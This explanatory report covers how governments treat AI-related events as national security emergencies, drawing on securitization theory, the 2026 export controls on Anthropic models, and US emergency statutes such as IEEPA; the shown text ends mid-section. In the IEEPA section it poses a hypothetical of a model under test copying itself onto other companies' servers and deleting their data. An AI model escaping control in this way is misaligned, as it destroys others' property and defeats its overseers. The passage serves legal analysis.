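# How governments come to treat AI-related events as national security emergencies

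## What it means to treat an event as a national security emergency

Governments handle most trouble involving artificial intelligence (AI) as they would trouble with any other product. Regulators investigate, injured people sue, prosecutors bring charges, and the company fixes the fault. Occasionally security officials take over a case, and more rarely a head of government declares a formal emergency. In this report, an AI-related event is either an incident that an AI system caused or enabled, or the release or discovery of a capability that officials regard as dangerous, so an event may have no victims. Escalation means moving such an event out of ordinary regulation and into some form of security handling, and does not refer to military escalation.

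The word "emergency" is used loosely, which makes it hard to discuss what triggers escalation. A senator, an incident-response team and a president could all call the same event an emergency, but the senator would be applying a political label, the response team an operational grade, and the president a legal status.

### Label, grade and status

On 2 December 2026 Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, told the Senate that "AI is a national emergency" and called for "immediate and bold action from Congress". The speech changed no law, as Gioino pointed out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (2026). Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, only the president can declare a national emergency. No vote followed the speech. Sanders's bill, which he wrote with Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable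 than humans. The bill has been in the Senate Commerce Committee since September, and the Trump administration has dismissed such appeals, according to Raw Story's *Alarms blare as 'unprecedented threat' facing US roils lawmaker* (2026).

The phrase may still help Sanders collect votes. Democrats won both chambers in November, and he plans to bring the bill back in January. But he wants a statute, which Congress could pass with no emergency in force. If the bill fails, the phrase alone will not give any official the power to stop a company from training a model.

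Security labels of this kind have become common. In May 2026 Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, wrote about the latest models with strong hacking abilities: "These product releases are now national security events." Mahmood's *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues for what officials should do, but it doesn't give them any power either.

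People who respond to cyber attacks use "emergency" as the name of a severity grade. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sorts attacks into six categories in *Categorising UK cyber incidents* (2023). Category 1, the highest, is a "national cyber emergency", which is an attack that disrupts essential services for a sustained period or affects national security, with severe economic or social consequences or loss of life. The category determines who leads the response. In Category 1, ministers lead through COBR, the government's crisis committee, while the NCSC coordinates the technical response and advises the victim. In Category 6, which covers attacks on individuals, local police lead. The scheme creates no new legal powers. Category 1 incidents are rare. In the year to August 2025, the NCSC counted 204 "nationally significant" incidents, meaning those in the top three categories,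 and none was in Category 1, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK: NCSC Reports 130% Spike in "Nationally Significant" Cyber Incidents*.

The United States has a similar scale. The *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, reserve the top grade, "Emergency (Black)", for an imminent threat to wide-scale critical infrastructure, the stability of the national government or American lives. Anything at Level 3 or higher counts as a "significant cyber incident", according to Cyber Defense Magazine. President Obama's 2016 directive, *United States Cyber Incident Coordination*, defines such an incident as one likely to cause "demonstrable harm" to national security, foreign relations, the economy, or the public's confidence, liberties, health or safety. Agencies can then form a joint coordination group, but under the directive the group is "not to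 alter agency authorities", and grading an attack "Emergency (Black)" would not give the FBI any new powers.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers*, a legal emergency requires the president to formally declare it and name the statutory powers he intends to use, and Congress has a way to override him. Even a president could not create a legal emergency just by calling AI a national emergency, as Sanders did. The formal declaration matters because it lets the president use emergency powers that Congress has written into other statutes. For example, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets a president restrict transactions after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat.

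### Five forms of handling

Labels aside, a government that learns of an AI-related event can handle it in five ways.

Ordinary regulation is the default. Officials and courts apply product, consumer, civil or criminal law, or sector-specific rules, without using security powers. Obama's directive similarly states that existing policies can handle "the vast majority" of cyber incidents.

In security monitoring, security bodies follow an event and ask questions but use no special powers. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary channel of this kind for AI companies and the government to work together on releasing frontier models, the most capable ones. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that later that month another developer showed the government what its new models could do before launch and, at the government's request,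 released them first to a small group of trusted partners. This is a borderline case, but it counts as monitoring because no binding order obliged the company to agree. The Commerce Department had imposed controls on a competitor's models two weeks earlier, however, so the company was probably under more pressure to agree than the word "request" suggests.

A security measure is a binding act, such as an export control, that officials take under a national security power without declaring an emergency. Officials can impose one through an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a single company that it now needs an export licence. Lawfare noted that the requirement applies immediately, without rulemaking or public comment.

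A graded incident is an event that officials have rated on a published severity scale at a level that triggers special coordination. The British and American scales above are for cyber attacks, so they cover an AI-related event only if it is also a cyber incident. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. A Chinese standards committee has since adopted, for AI emergencies, the four-stage response system that officials already use for natural disasters and severe accidents.

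A declared emergency is a formal legal status, which an authorised official proclaims and which unlocks powers unavailable in normal times.

### Why the five are not steps on one ladder

Actual events do not move through the five forms in that order as they get worse, though the order makes the forms look like stages of escalation.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of them, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department imposed the requirement with a single letter, which required neither a declaration of emergency nor a severity grade. Mayer Brown describes two legal grounds for the letter, neither of which depends on how much damage anyone has suffered.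 One concerns emerging technology essential to national security, and the other concerns the risk that an item reaches foreign military intelligence.

President Biden's order of 9 August 2023 on outbound investment is the reverse case, an emergency declared without an incident. He declared a national emergency under IEEPA because "countries of concern" were advancing in semiconductors, quantum technology and AI for military and intelligence purposes, and because American investors' money and expertise might help them advance faster. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2023), refers to "comprehensive, long-term strategies", which a severity scale cannot grade.

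An older and odder example is the national emergency that President George W. Bush declared in August 2001 over a threat related to the expiry of the Export Administration Act of 1979. For practical purposes, the emergency was that the law had expired. Some sanctions powers still depend on that declaration, so presidents have kept renewing it, most recently in the Federal Register notice *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2025).

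Whether the government treated an event as a national security emergency therefore depends on which sense of the term is meant. The June controls were not an emergency in the legal sense, but a customer in Canada who lost access overnight might reasonably have considered them one.

### What depends on the form

The form this treatment takes determines who is in charge. For a significant cyber incident in the United States, the 2016 directive divides the lead among three agencies. The Justice Department, through the FBI, leads on pursuing the attacker, the Department of Homeland Security on helping the victim, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence on intelligence. One department can handle a security measure alone. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the June controls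 had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. Under the 2023 declaration, the president gave the task to the Treasury secretary, who has to consult Commerce and other departments.

Officials' powers to compel differ even more. A grade does not oblige a private victim to do anything. The NCSC gives advice, and the American directive leaves a private company to manage the effects on its business. A licence requirement, by contrast, took two products off the market worldwide. The 2023 declaration allows the Treasury to demand information by subpoena, prohibit transactions, and make an investor sell what it bought in breach of the rules. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how well the US government could detect and respond to AI-related threats, raises a harder case, in which officials must swiftly halt the development or deployment of a dangerous system, perhaps by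 shutting down a data centre. A grade would not give them that authority. A letter like the one in June probably would not either, since that letter restricted access to the models by foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, but did not forbid the company to keep building them.

Of the forms discussed here, the declared emergency was the most open. Biden's reasons appeared in the government's official journal, and the Treasury had to publish its draft rules for public comment. Anthropic received the June measure privately, and outside lawyers at first had to guess its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identified the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 only as the most likely one. When a court reviews an export control, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Judicial review of agency action* lets the government show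 the judge any classified grounds in private, without the other side present. In cyber incidents, federal responders protect the details and generally let the victim decide what to tell the public.

Each chamber of Congress must meet within six months of an emergency declaration, and every six months after that, to consider a vote on ending the emergency, according to the statute's text on GovInfo. The June controls began and ended well within six months, and the scrutiny they received was improvised. A congressional letter of 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), told the commerce secretary that his action appeared to be a "significant new application" of export powers and raised questions for the whole industry. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's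 authority. It dropped the suit once foreign access was restored, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the case never tested whether Commerce had the power it used.

Governments also end these responses in different ways. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick both imposed and lifted the June controls by letter. On 26 June he let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again and wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards", without spelling them out, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the remaining restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after the first order, as Cyber Security News reported in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). A declared emergency lapses after a year unless the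 president renews it, which takes a one-page notice. President Trump renewed the 2023 investment emergency on 3 August 2026 with the notice *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to the Advancement by Countries* (Federal Register, 2026), and that emergency is now in its fourth year.

These laws and severity scales fit AI poorly. IEEPA requires a threat that comes at least in large part from abroad, export law developed around goods and technical files that cross a border, and cyber severity scales mostly measure harm to systems and services. An AI-related event can start inside an American company, involve a model that customers use over the internet but never possess, and alarm officials before anything has visibly gone wrong.

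## Theories of how an issue becomes a security matter

Officials can take security measures over an AI model before it has harmed anyone, so the amount of damage cannot by itself explain which events they treat as security matters. Road accidents kill far more people than terrorism does, yet governments leave them to ordinary regulators. Scholars of international relations have tried to explain these choices since the 1990s, and political scientists who study how issues reach a government's agenda have a competing explanation.

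### The Copenhagen School

The best-known theory comes from Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, whose 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* became the standard text of the Copenhagen School. They argue that no issue is a security matter by nature, and that an issue becomes one when someone with authority presents it as a threat to survival and other people accept the claim. They called this process securitization.

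The securitizing actor is the person, usually a political leader or an official, who claims that something is in danger. The referent object is the thing the actor says is in danger. Traditionally it is the state or the nation, but it can be an economy, a culture or all of humanity. The audience is the group whose acceptance the actor needs. If the audience accepts the claim, the actor can take exceptional measures, meaning acts that would normally break legal or social rules.

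The claim that an issue is a security threat is a "speech act", a philosopher's term for an utterance that performs an action, as a promise does. If the audience doesn't accept the claim, it remains a "securitizing move", a term that fairly describes Bernie Sanders's speech in December. *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (Hansen and Nissenbaum, 2009) quotes the test set by Buzan and his colleagues, under which an argument succeeds when it has "sufficient effect to make an audience tolerate violations of rules".

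The 1998 book places public issues on a spectrum, from those the state does not deal with, through ordinary public policy, to those officials handle quickly and outside the normal rules. Hansen and Nissenbaum object that the first category is nearly empty because states regulate almost everything. They would use it instead for issues that specialists settle by consensus while politicians and the media pay no attention. AI regulation includes issues of this kind, such as technical standards that few people outside a committee read, as well as ordinary policy issues, such as bills that legislators fight over.

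The concept of the audience is the weakest part of the theory. Buzan and his colleagues define the audience only as "those the securitizing act attempts to convince", which could mean voters, legislators, allied governments or a few colleagues. When the commerce secretary restricted Anthropic's models by letter in June 2026, he did not have to convince Congress or the public first. A defender of the theory could count people inside the government as his audience, but almost any decision would then have one.

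### What cyber security added

In 1998 the Copenhagen School dismissed the Pentagon's attempt to present computer hacking as a catastrophic threat, because it thought the attempt had no knock-on effects for other security issues. In 2009 Hansen and Nissenbaum argued that events had made this judgement out of date. President Clinton had set up a commission on critical infrastructure in 1996, President Bush had issued a national cyberspace strategy in 2003, and a NATO-backed cyber defence centre had opened in Estonia in 2008, a year after attacks there that many people called the first war in cyberspace.

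According to one explanation, computer networks became a security matter because advocates tied them to things people already wanted the state to protect. A broken server is only a technical fault until a speaker connects it to the banks, the armed forces or society as a whole.

"Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School" describes three ways in which speakers present cyber threats as a security matter. The first, hypersecuritization, relies on scenarios in which one failure sets off many others almost at once. Nuclear strategists could point to Hiroshima, but cyber security had no such disaster of its own, so its advocates warned of an "electronic Pearl Harbor". Without a precedent, sceptics can accuse the advocates of exaggerating, but nobody can show that the disaster will not happen, and being wrong could do great harm. Warnings about advanced AI are hard to settle for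 the same reason.

Speakers also appeal to everyday experience. One example is the server failure at the Danish Medicines Agency that left 20,000 Danes without their medication in June 2007. Someone whose credit card details have been stolen may also find it easier to believe that foreign hackers could loot a bank. However, *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), which distinguishes strategic from commercial AI, predicts that advanced AI will be easier to securitize where people have no direct experience of it, because they have nothing to compare with an abstract warning. If so, moving development into classified programmes would also make a government's warnings harder to dispute. The two claims are compatible if the effect depends on the kind of experience. Being defrauded with a cloned voice may make people more likely to believe the warnings, while using a chatbot for recipes may make them less likely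 to.

The third way, which Hansen and Nissenbaum call technification, relies on the authority of experts. Few politicians or voters can assess a software vulnerability, and military or commercial secrecy hides much of the evidence, so computer scientists become securitizing actors who can speak with authority about dangers that most people cannot check. Their language also makes a political choice look like a technical necessity, which makes it harder to oppose. The problem is probably worse for AI, because the people who know most about an unreleased model usually work for the company that wants to sell it.

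### The Paris School

While the Copenhagen School looks for a dramatic moment at which an issue becomes a security matter, the Paris School, whose best-known member is Didier Bigo, studies the everyday work of security agencies. E-International Relations' *Multidisciplinary Approaches to Security* traces the Paris School's approach to the sociology of Pierre Bourdieu and Michel Foucault, and to the belief that practices matter as well as speeches. Philippe Bourbeau's *Moving Forward Together* (2014) calls the Copenhagen approach a logic of exception and the Paris approach a logic of routine, in which bureaucrats and security professionals produce security through patterned, repeated work.

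On the second view, AI can become a security matter without an official persuading anyone that it threatens the nation's survival. Export control offices already review sensitive technology, and intelligence agencies already track foreign laboratories. When AI models become capable enough to interest these agencies, staff extend their existing forms, lists and tests to cover them. They may have been handling the issue for years before a minister gives a speech about it.

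Bigo is sceptical of AI-catastrophe talk for related reasons. He argues that the fear of AI replacing the human species, like warnings of hybrid cyber threats, serves to continue existing practices of power. He may be right about how some institutions use the fear, but that does not settle whether the danger is real. The Copenhagen School's theory has the same limit. Both accounts explain how people come to treat something as a threat, and an accurate warning can spread by the same means as a false one.

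The two logics can also reinforce each other. A government may create an office or a reporting rule in response to a crisis, and the office's staff can then handle the next event without anyone declaring a crisis.

### Studies of AI

Scholars have applied securitization theory to AI for several years, including Jinghan Zeng, who wrote about China in 2021. The newer studies mostly analyse documents.

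Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, coded 25 American texts from government bodies, technical organisations and the press. They found two kinds of security language in the government texts. Threat-based language names an adversary and calls for urgent, exceptional action. Risk-based language describes diffuse future harms and calls for precautions and regulation. The 2019 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, mentions China 696 times. Militarization accounted for 10.67% of the codings in that report and 1.60% of those in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, while regulation accounted for 3.34% and 20.32%, respectively.

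The pattern suggests that an institution's mandate shapes how it describes AI, as the Paris School would expect. The paper also considers whether the party in power explains the difference, since most of the threat-based documents date from President Trump's first term, but it covers too few texts to tell. A document's language also doesn't reliably show which powers a government will use. Biden, for example, declared a national emergency over investment in Chinese technology, including AI, less than three months before he signed his risk-based order.

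In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared official texts from the European Union, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025. They measured which words appear within 15 words of each other more often than chance would predict. The word most closely associated with "safety" was "health" in the European texts and "robustness" in the American ones. For the Chinese *anquan*, which means both safety and security, it was "stability". Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary to govern different things: a product that needs certification in the EU, a system to optimise in the US, and part of the social infrastructure in China.

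If governments define AI risks differently, the same AI-related event could become a different problem in each jurisdiction. A model that produces convincing false news might count as a compliance failure in Brussels and a threat to public order in Beijing. But officials have time to draft laws and strategies, and they may act differently in the week after an incident.

### Threats to all humanity

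Many warnings about AI describe a danger to everyone. Buzan and Wæver coined the term "macrosecuritization" for claims that something larger than a state is in danger. Nathan Sears wrote his dissertation on why such claims so often fail, and its abstract appears in a memorial post, *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*.

No world authority can speak or act for humanity, so the great powers decide. Their leaders hear two competing accounts of the technology. In one, it endangers everybody and states should restrain it together. In the other, the danger is that a rival will get it first. Sears studied the attempt to put atomic energy under international control from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI from 2014 onward. He argued that three things influence which account prevails: how stable the balance of power is, how strong the domestic groups promoting each account are, and what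 leaders believe about the threat. Attempts at joint restraint fail when fear of the rival outweighs fear of the shared danger.

The nuclear case shows that macrosecuritisation can fail early. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) extends Sears's argument, and its author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, describes Truman as only half persuaded by international control and Stalin as apparently never having considered it. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about how dangerous it was. By the time they agreed, states had built their defences around it and it had become hard to give up. In surveys, many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizable chance of killing them, yet most did not name it among their country's biggest problems, which suggests that people can accept that a threat is existential and still give priority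 to issues such as inflation.

*Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024) finds that no attempt at macrosecuritization has succeeded for nuclear weapons or climate change. Think Global Health reports that treating pandemics and climate change as security matters became orthodoxy in American policy but still failed. Officials accepted the label but did not get the protection it was supposed to bring, so this failure differs from the one in 1946. Sears's definition does not distinguish between these failures, because he counts an attempt as failed if states do not reduce the danger enough, whatever they have come to believe about it.

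National security framing does not always prevent cooperation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that states dismantled biological weapons programmes for national security reasons before negotiating the Biological Weapons Convention. They think AI could follow a similar path. A government that makes companies guard their model weights (the files that contain a trained model) against Chinese theft would also keep them from terrorists. The same framing could instead intensify an AI race or, in the extreme case, tempt a state to strike a rival's data centres before falling too far behind.

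### Focusing events and policy windows

Securitization theory explains little about timing, which is central to an account by the political scientist John Kingdon. He described three streams that normally run independently: problems that people notice, policy proposals that specialists develop, and politics, which includes elections and the public mood. A proposal is most likely to be adopted when the three meet during a brief "policy window". Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) adds that the strongest proposals are technically viable and easy to implement, and that a change in politics can be as small as the appointment of a judge.

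A disaster can create an opening for policy change by drawing attention to a problem. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most of them changed which issues dominated debate in their field. They could also mobilise interest groups, some trying to widen the issue and others to contain it. After an AI incident, critics might try to make it a national issue, and the company involved might work just as hard to keep it a technical one.

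Scholars disagree about what counts as a focusing event. In a later workshop paper, Birkland (2018) argued that Kingdon's description was too broad and that most researchers had adopted a narrower one, a sudden and unpredictable event that pushes everything else off the agenda. The encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* calls focusing events sudden, rare and harmful, and notes that they work differently in different policy fields. The definition matters for AI. A company's discovery that its new model can break into banks may be sudden and rare, but it harms no one until somebody uses the model that way. A definition that requires harm would exclude such a discovery, though it could still open one of Kingdon's windows.

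Kingdon's account also explains why a response may fit the event badly. Officials under pressure reach for an existing proposal, which its authors may have written for another problem. The account does not require an incident, either. Sanders's bill is already drafted, and the politics stream will change in January, when the Democrats take over both chambers.

### What each account predicts

Applied to the same AI-related event, the accounts lead to different expectations.

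| Account | Who must speak | Who must agree | Form of the response | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen School | A leader or senior official who calls the event a threat to survival | An audience able to refuse, such as Congress or the public | Measures that break the normal rules | Exceptional measures that come before anyone has argued for them |
| Paris School | Nobody in public | The agencies that share the work | A tool the agency already uses, now applied to AI | A new power or lead agency that owes its existence to a public campaign |
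| Expert authority | Technical experts, with politicians repeating their warnings | People who cannot check the evidence themselves | Steps that officials present as technical necessities | Officials who escalate against the advice of most experts |
| Threats to humanity | Leaders who describe a danger to everyone | The other great powers | Joint limits if they agree, national measures if they do not | Binding joint limits at a time of intense rivalry |
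| Policy windows | Advocates with a proposal ready | Whoever must adopt it, while attention lasts | The waiting proposal, even if it fits poorly | A response that officials devise from scratch, or escalation with no trigger in events or politics |

A determined supporter could defend any of these theories against contrary evidence. A Copenhagen theorist can find an audience after the fact, and a Paris theorist can describe almost any act of government as routine. The order of events is harder to reinterpret. Persuasion may have mattered if the public argument came before the measure, but routine is the better explanation if an agency acted under an old rule and the speeches came later. It also helps to know whether a draft of the measure existed before the event.

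### Should AI be framed as a security matter?

The Copenhagen School itself thought securitization should be avoided in the long run and preferred to return issues to ordinary politics. Martin (2022), in *Climate Change and Global Security*, lists common worries about security framing, including stronger executive power, secrecy and the suspension of individual rights. Critics of AI policy have added that the language of security can make the technology less safe.

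Khlaaf and Myers West begin *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) with the nuclear industry. Every safety assessment needs a threshold, the level of risk above which somebody must act. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed limiting deaths from nuclear power to about 100 a year per million people. He thought experts should measure the risk and leave society to decide how much to accept. In the United States, elected representatives and regulators took part in that decision even during an arms race with the Soviet Union.

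Nobody has agreed on such thresholds for AI. Without them, according to Khlaaf and Myers West, AI companies and some AI safety organisations have used talk of a race with China and of "existential" risk to justify putting models into military systems quickly. They have also loosened the meaning of engineering terms such as "safety case", so that a system can appear to meet a standard it has never met. This could make weapons and infrastructure easier for an adversary to attack. The argument applies most directly to military purchasing. An order that takes a model off the market also uses security language, but it does not lower the standard the model has to meet.

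In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China, but Congress did not enact the ban. Abiri argues that the belief depends on three assumptions: that a lead will last, that regulation seriously slows innovation, and that getting ahead makes a country safer on balance. He challenges the first by citing figures in which the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months.

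The case for giving up oversight depends heavily on the first assumption. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the United States should treat superintelligence as a matter of national security, and that a lead of a year or two would leave a reasonable margin to get safety right, while a lead of a month or two would not. If rivals catch up as fast as Abiri's figures suggest, there may be no time left for safety work, and the case for giving up oversight becomes much weaker. Abiri's figures come from performance tests, however, and a small gap in test results could hide a larger one in what a country can do with its models.

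Defenders of security framing usually argue that only security institutions can act fast enough. The June letter took effect at once, while Sanders's bill has been in committee since September. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells make a version of this argument, writing that setting a state apparatus in motion is a more feasible first step than launching a multilateral effort. They also cite Jade Leung's 2019 prediction that states would restrict AI developers for national security reasons, through policies such as export controls.

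A government that learns that an AI model can help make a pathogen cannot wait for a new statute. But it can act quickly without treating the event as a national security matter if the legislature has already given a civilian regulator the power to do so. In March 2019, for example, American aviation officials grounded the Boeing 737 MAX under aviation safety law, without treating the aircraft as a national security threat. Where no AI regulator has a comparable power, officials will use whatever powers the security agencies have, even if those powers are poorly suited to the problem.

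The two sides are often talking about different threats. The critics of regulation whom Abiri describes fear a rival country, which favours building faster, while people who want security agencies to be able to stop a dangerous model fear the model itself. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the effects depend more on how a government describes the threat and what it then does than on whom it says it is protecting. They prefer risk management within ordinary policy, and note that much of AI regulation needs no security framing. Biden's 2023 order required developers of the largest models to report their training and test results, as drug makers and airlines routinely do. They think a system in which the government registered, monitored and controlled every model above a certain capability would probably need securitization first.

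## Legal texts: the emergency and security powers a US president can use

American law contains no emergency power written for AI. A president who wanted to act against a dangerous AI system would have to use statutes that Congress wrote for sanctions, exports, military supply, disaster relief and wartime control of telegraphs. Some of these statutes apply only after a formal declaration of emergency. Others, including the export power that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June 2026, require no declaration.

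The Constitution does not mention emergency power, as Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024) explain in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, a report for Congress. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, presidents facing a crisis often acted without permission from Congress, which decided afterwards whether to approve. They risked impeachment and personal lawsuits by doing so. In the twentieth century, Congress began to grant powers in advance. Presidents can still claim to act on constitutional authority alone, but the Supreme Court rejected such a claim in 1952, after President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War. That ruling gave presidents' lawyers good reason to look for a statute first.

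### The National Emergencies Act

In the 1970s, congressional investigations showed that old declarations had kept the country under emergency rule for over four decades. Congress passed the *National Emergencies Act* (1976) to end the powers that rested on those declarations and to set a procedure for new ones. The Act mainly lets a president activate emergency powers contained in other laws. Casey and colleagues count 117 such laws, and other counts reach about 150.

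The president first declares the emergency in a proclamation, which he must immediately send to Congress and publish in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Officials may use an emergency power only after the president names the statute that grants it. He can name statutes in later executive orders, so he can declare an emergency on the first day of a crisis and add powers as it develops. His administration must also keep an index of its emergency orders and report the emergency's costs to Congress for each six-month period.

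To renew an emergency, the president must publish a notice and send it to Congress in the 90 days before each anniversary. The president can renew an emergency any number of times, and the oldest one under the Act, from 1979, is still in force. Casey and colleagues report that some experts regard the yearly review as a formality.

Congress can end an emergency by passing a joint resolution. The Act provides a fast track, under which a committee has 15 days to report the resolution and the full chamber votes within three days after that, unless the chamber decides otherwise. The president can veto the resolution, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The original Act let the two chambers end an emergency with a resolution that didn't need the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that legislative vetoes of this kind were unconstitutional, and Congress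 then changed the law to require a joint resolution.

Elena Chachko, a law professor at Berkeley, writes in Notice & Comment's *Learning Resources and the New Emergency Law* that Congress faces an almost insurmountable bar to ending a national emergency. Congress failed to stop President Trump from using an emergency to pay for a border wall, and failed again when members tried to end one of the emergencies behind his tariffs. Chachko counts 54 active national emergencies, up from 30 in 2013.

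The Act does not define "emergency". The closest it comes is a clause about the declarations in force in 1976, which explains the term as "a general declaration of emergency made by the President". That is circular, and it leaves the judgement to the president. He could declare an emergency over an AI model that had injured nobody, or decline to declare one over a system that had shut down a city's hospitals. Any limits come from the statutes he names, and he nearly always names IEEPA. The Brennan Center (2021), a legal institute that campaigns for limits on presidential power, found that IEEPA was the sole or primary authority for 65 of the 71 emergencies declared since 1976.

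### IEEPA and the accident at home

The *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (1977) sets a threshold that the National Emergencies Act lacks. To use its powers, the president must declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's economy, foreign policy or national security, and the threat must have its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States". The president may use the powers only against the declared threat, must make a new declaration for any new threat, and must tell Congress why the circumstances meet the threshold.

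After doing this, the president can investigate, block, regulate or prohibit transactions in property, and can make any person hand over records under oath. A company that wilfully disobeys risks a fine of $1 million, and an individual risks 20 years in prison. A company that obeys in good faith, such as a bank that freezes a customer's money on the government's instructions, is protected from lawsuits.

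An accident at an American laboratory fits this law badly. Suppose that a model under test in California copies itself onto the servers of other American companies and starts deleting their data. The threat is unusual and extraordinary by any ordinary reading, but its source is inside the United States. The president's lawyers would probably look for a foreign threat to cite instead. They could argue that foreign spies might steal the escaped model or that foreign hackers might imitate it, and they might well be right. That argument would support an order to keep foreigners away from the model, but it would be much harder to justify an order to stop training as a way of dealing with spies.

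IEEPA also limits what an order can cover. Its main power applies to property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". The property of a laboratory with foreign shareholders might meet that broad test, but a laboratory with American owners, staff and customers might have little property that an order could reach. Congress also exempted some things entirely, including personal communications that transfer nothing of value and "information or informational materials" in any format.

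It is unclear how firmly courts would enforce the foreign-source rule. In the tariff litigation, the government argued that judges cannot review an emergency declaration at all, and the Supreme Court decided the case without settling whether the declared threats met the threshold. The rule may therefore be a weaker restraint on a president who is determined to use emergency powers.

### What the courts have taken away

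For decades judges mostly deferred to presidents who invoked emergency statutes, but they have become less willing to do so. The clearest example is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used IEEPA to impose tariffs on nearly every trading partner. On 20 February 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorise any tariffs. Chachko cites an official estimate that the government will have to refund about $166 billion.

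The main dispute was whether the president's power to "regulate" imports includes the power to impose tariffs. The majority reasoned that regulating is different from taxing, that Congress names tariffs explicitly when it delegates the power to set them, and that no president had found such a power in IEEPA in almost 50 years. The other verbs in the same clause, such as "block" and "prohibit", describe ways of sanctioning foreigners or controlling Americans who trade with them, none of which raises revenue. Justice Kavanaugh, in dissent, thought tariffs were an obvious way to regulate imports and that Congress would have understood this in 1977, because a court had approved President Nixon's import surcharge under the predecessor statute two years earlier.

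The six justices in the majority disagreed about whether to rely on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress for a step of vast economic or political significance. Chief Justice Roberts and two colleagues relied on it, and Roberts wrote that emergency statutes are not exempt. Justice Kagan and two others thought that an ordinary reading of the text was enough. The part of Roberts's opinion on the doctrine is therefore not binding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026).

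The tariff ruling leaves most of IEEPA intact. The Court declined to define the full extent of the power to regulate imports, and it did not question the power to freeze assets or ban transactions. If a president used IEEPA to stop Americans from selling AI services to a hostile government, the ruling would do little to help the seller. It would be much more useful to an American laboratory ordered under IEEPA to shut down a model in the United States. The laboratory's lawyers could argue that no president had ever found such a power in the statute, and both halves of the majority found that kind of argument persuasive in the tariff case.

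Courts have also enforced the exemption for information. In 2020 President Trump tried to use IEEPA to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, and federal judges blocked him. According to Notice & Comment, they concluded that the exemption covered platforms that host content. Whether a chatbot's answers count as informational material is an open question, but a company facing an IEEPA order would argue that they do.

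Chachko proposes a different test, which she calls authority-matching. When a president uses a broad emergency statute in a new way, judges would ask whether Congress has already passed a narrower law on the subject. If it has, they would presume that the president must use that law instead. The test would have blocked the tariffs, because several tariff laws exist. But Congress has passed no general law on dangerous AI models, so a judge might find no narrower statute and allow the president to use the emergency power. If Congress passed a licensing law for AI, it would therefore limit presidents' use of emergency powers as well as regulate companies.

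### Export controls by letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires no emergency and, unlike IEEPA, no yearly renewal. The act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50* (2018), directs the executive to control exports for a list of security purposes, including keeping items out of activities meant to disrupt critical infrastructure. Under the act, "export" includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, though lawyers dispute whether using a model over the internet counts as an export.

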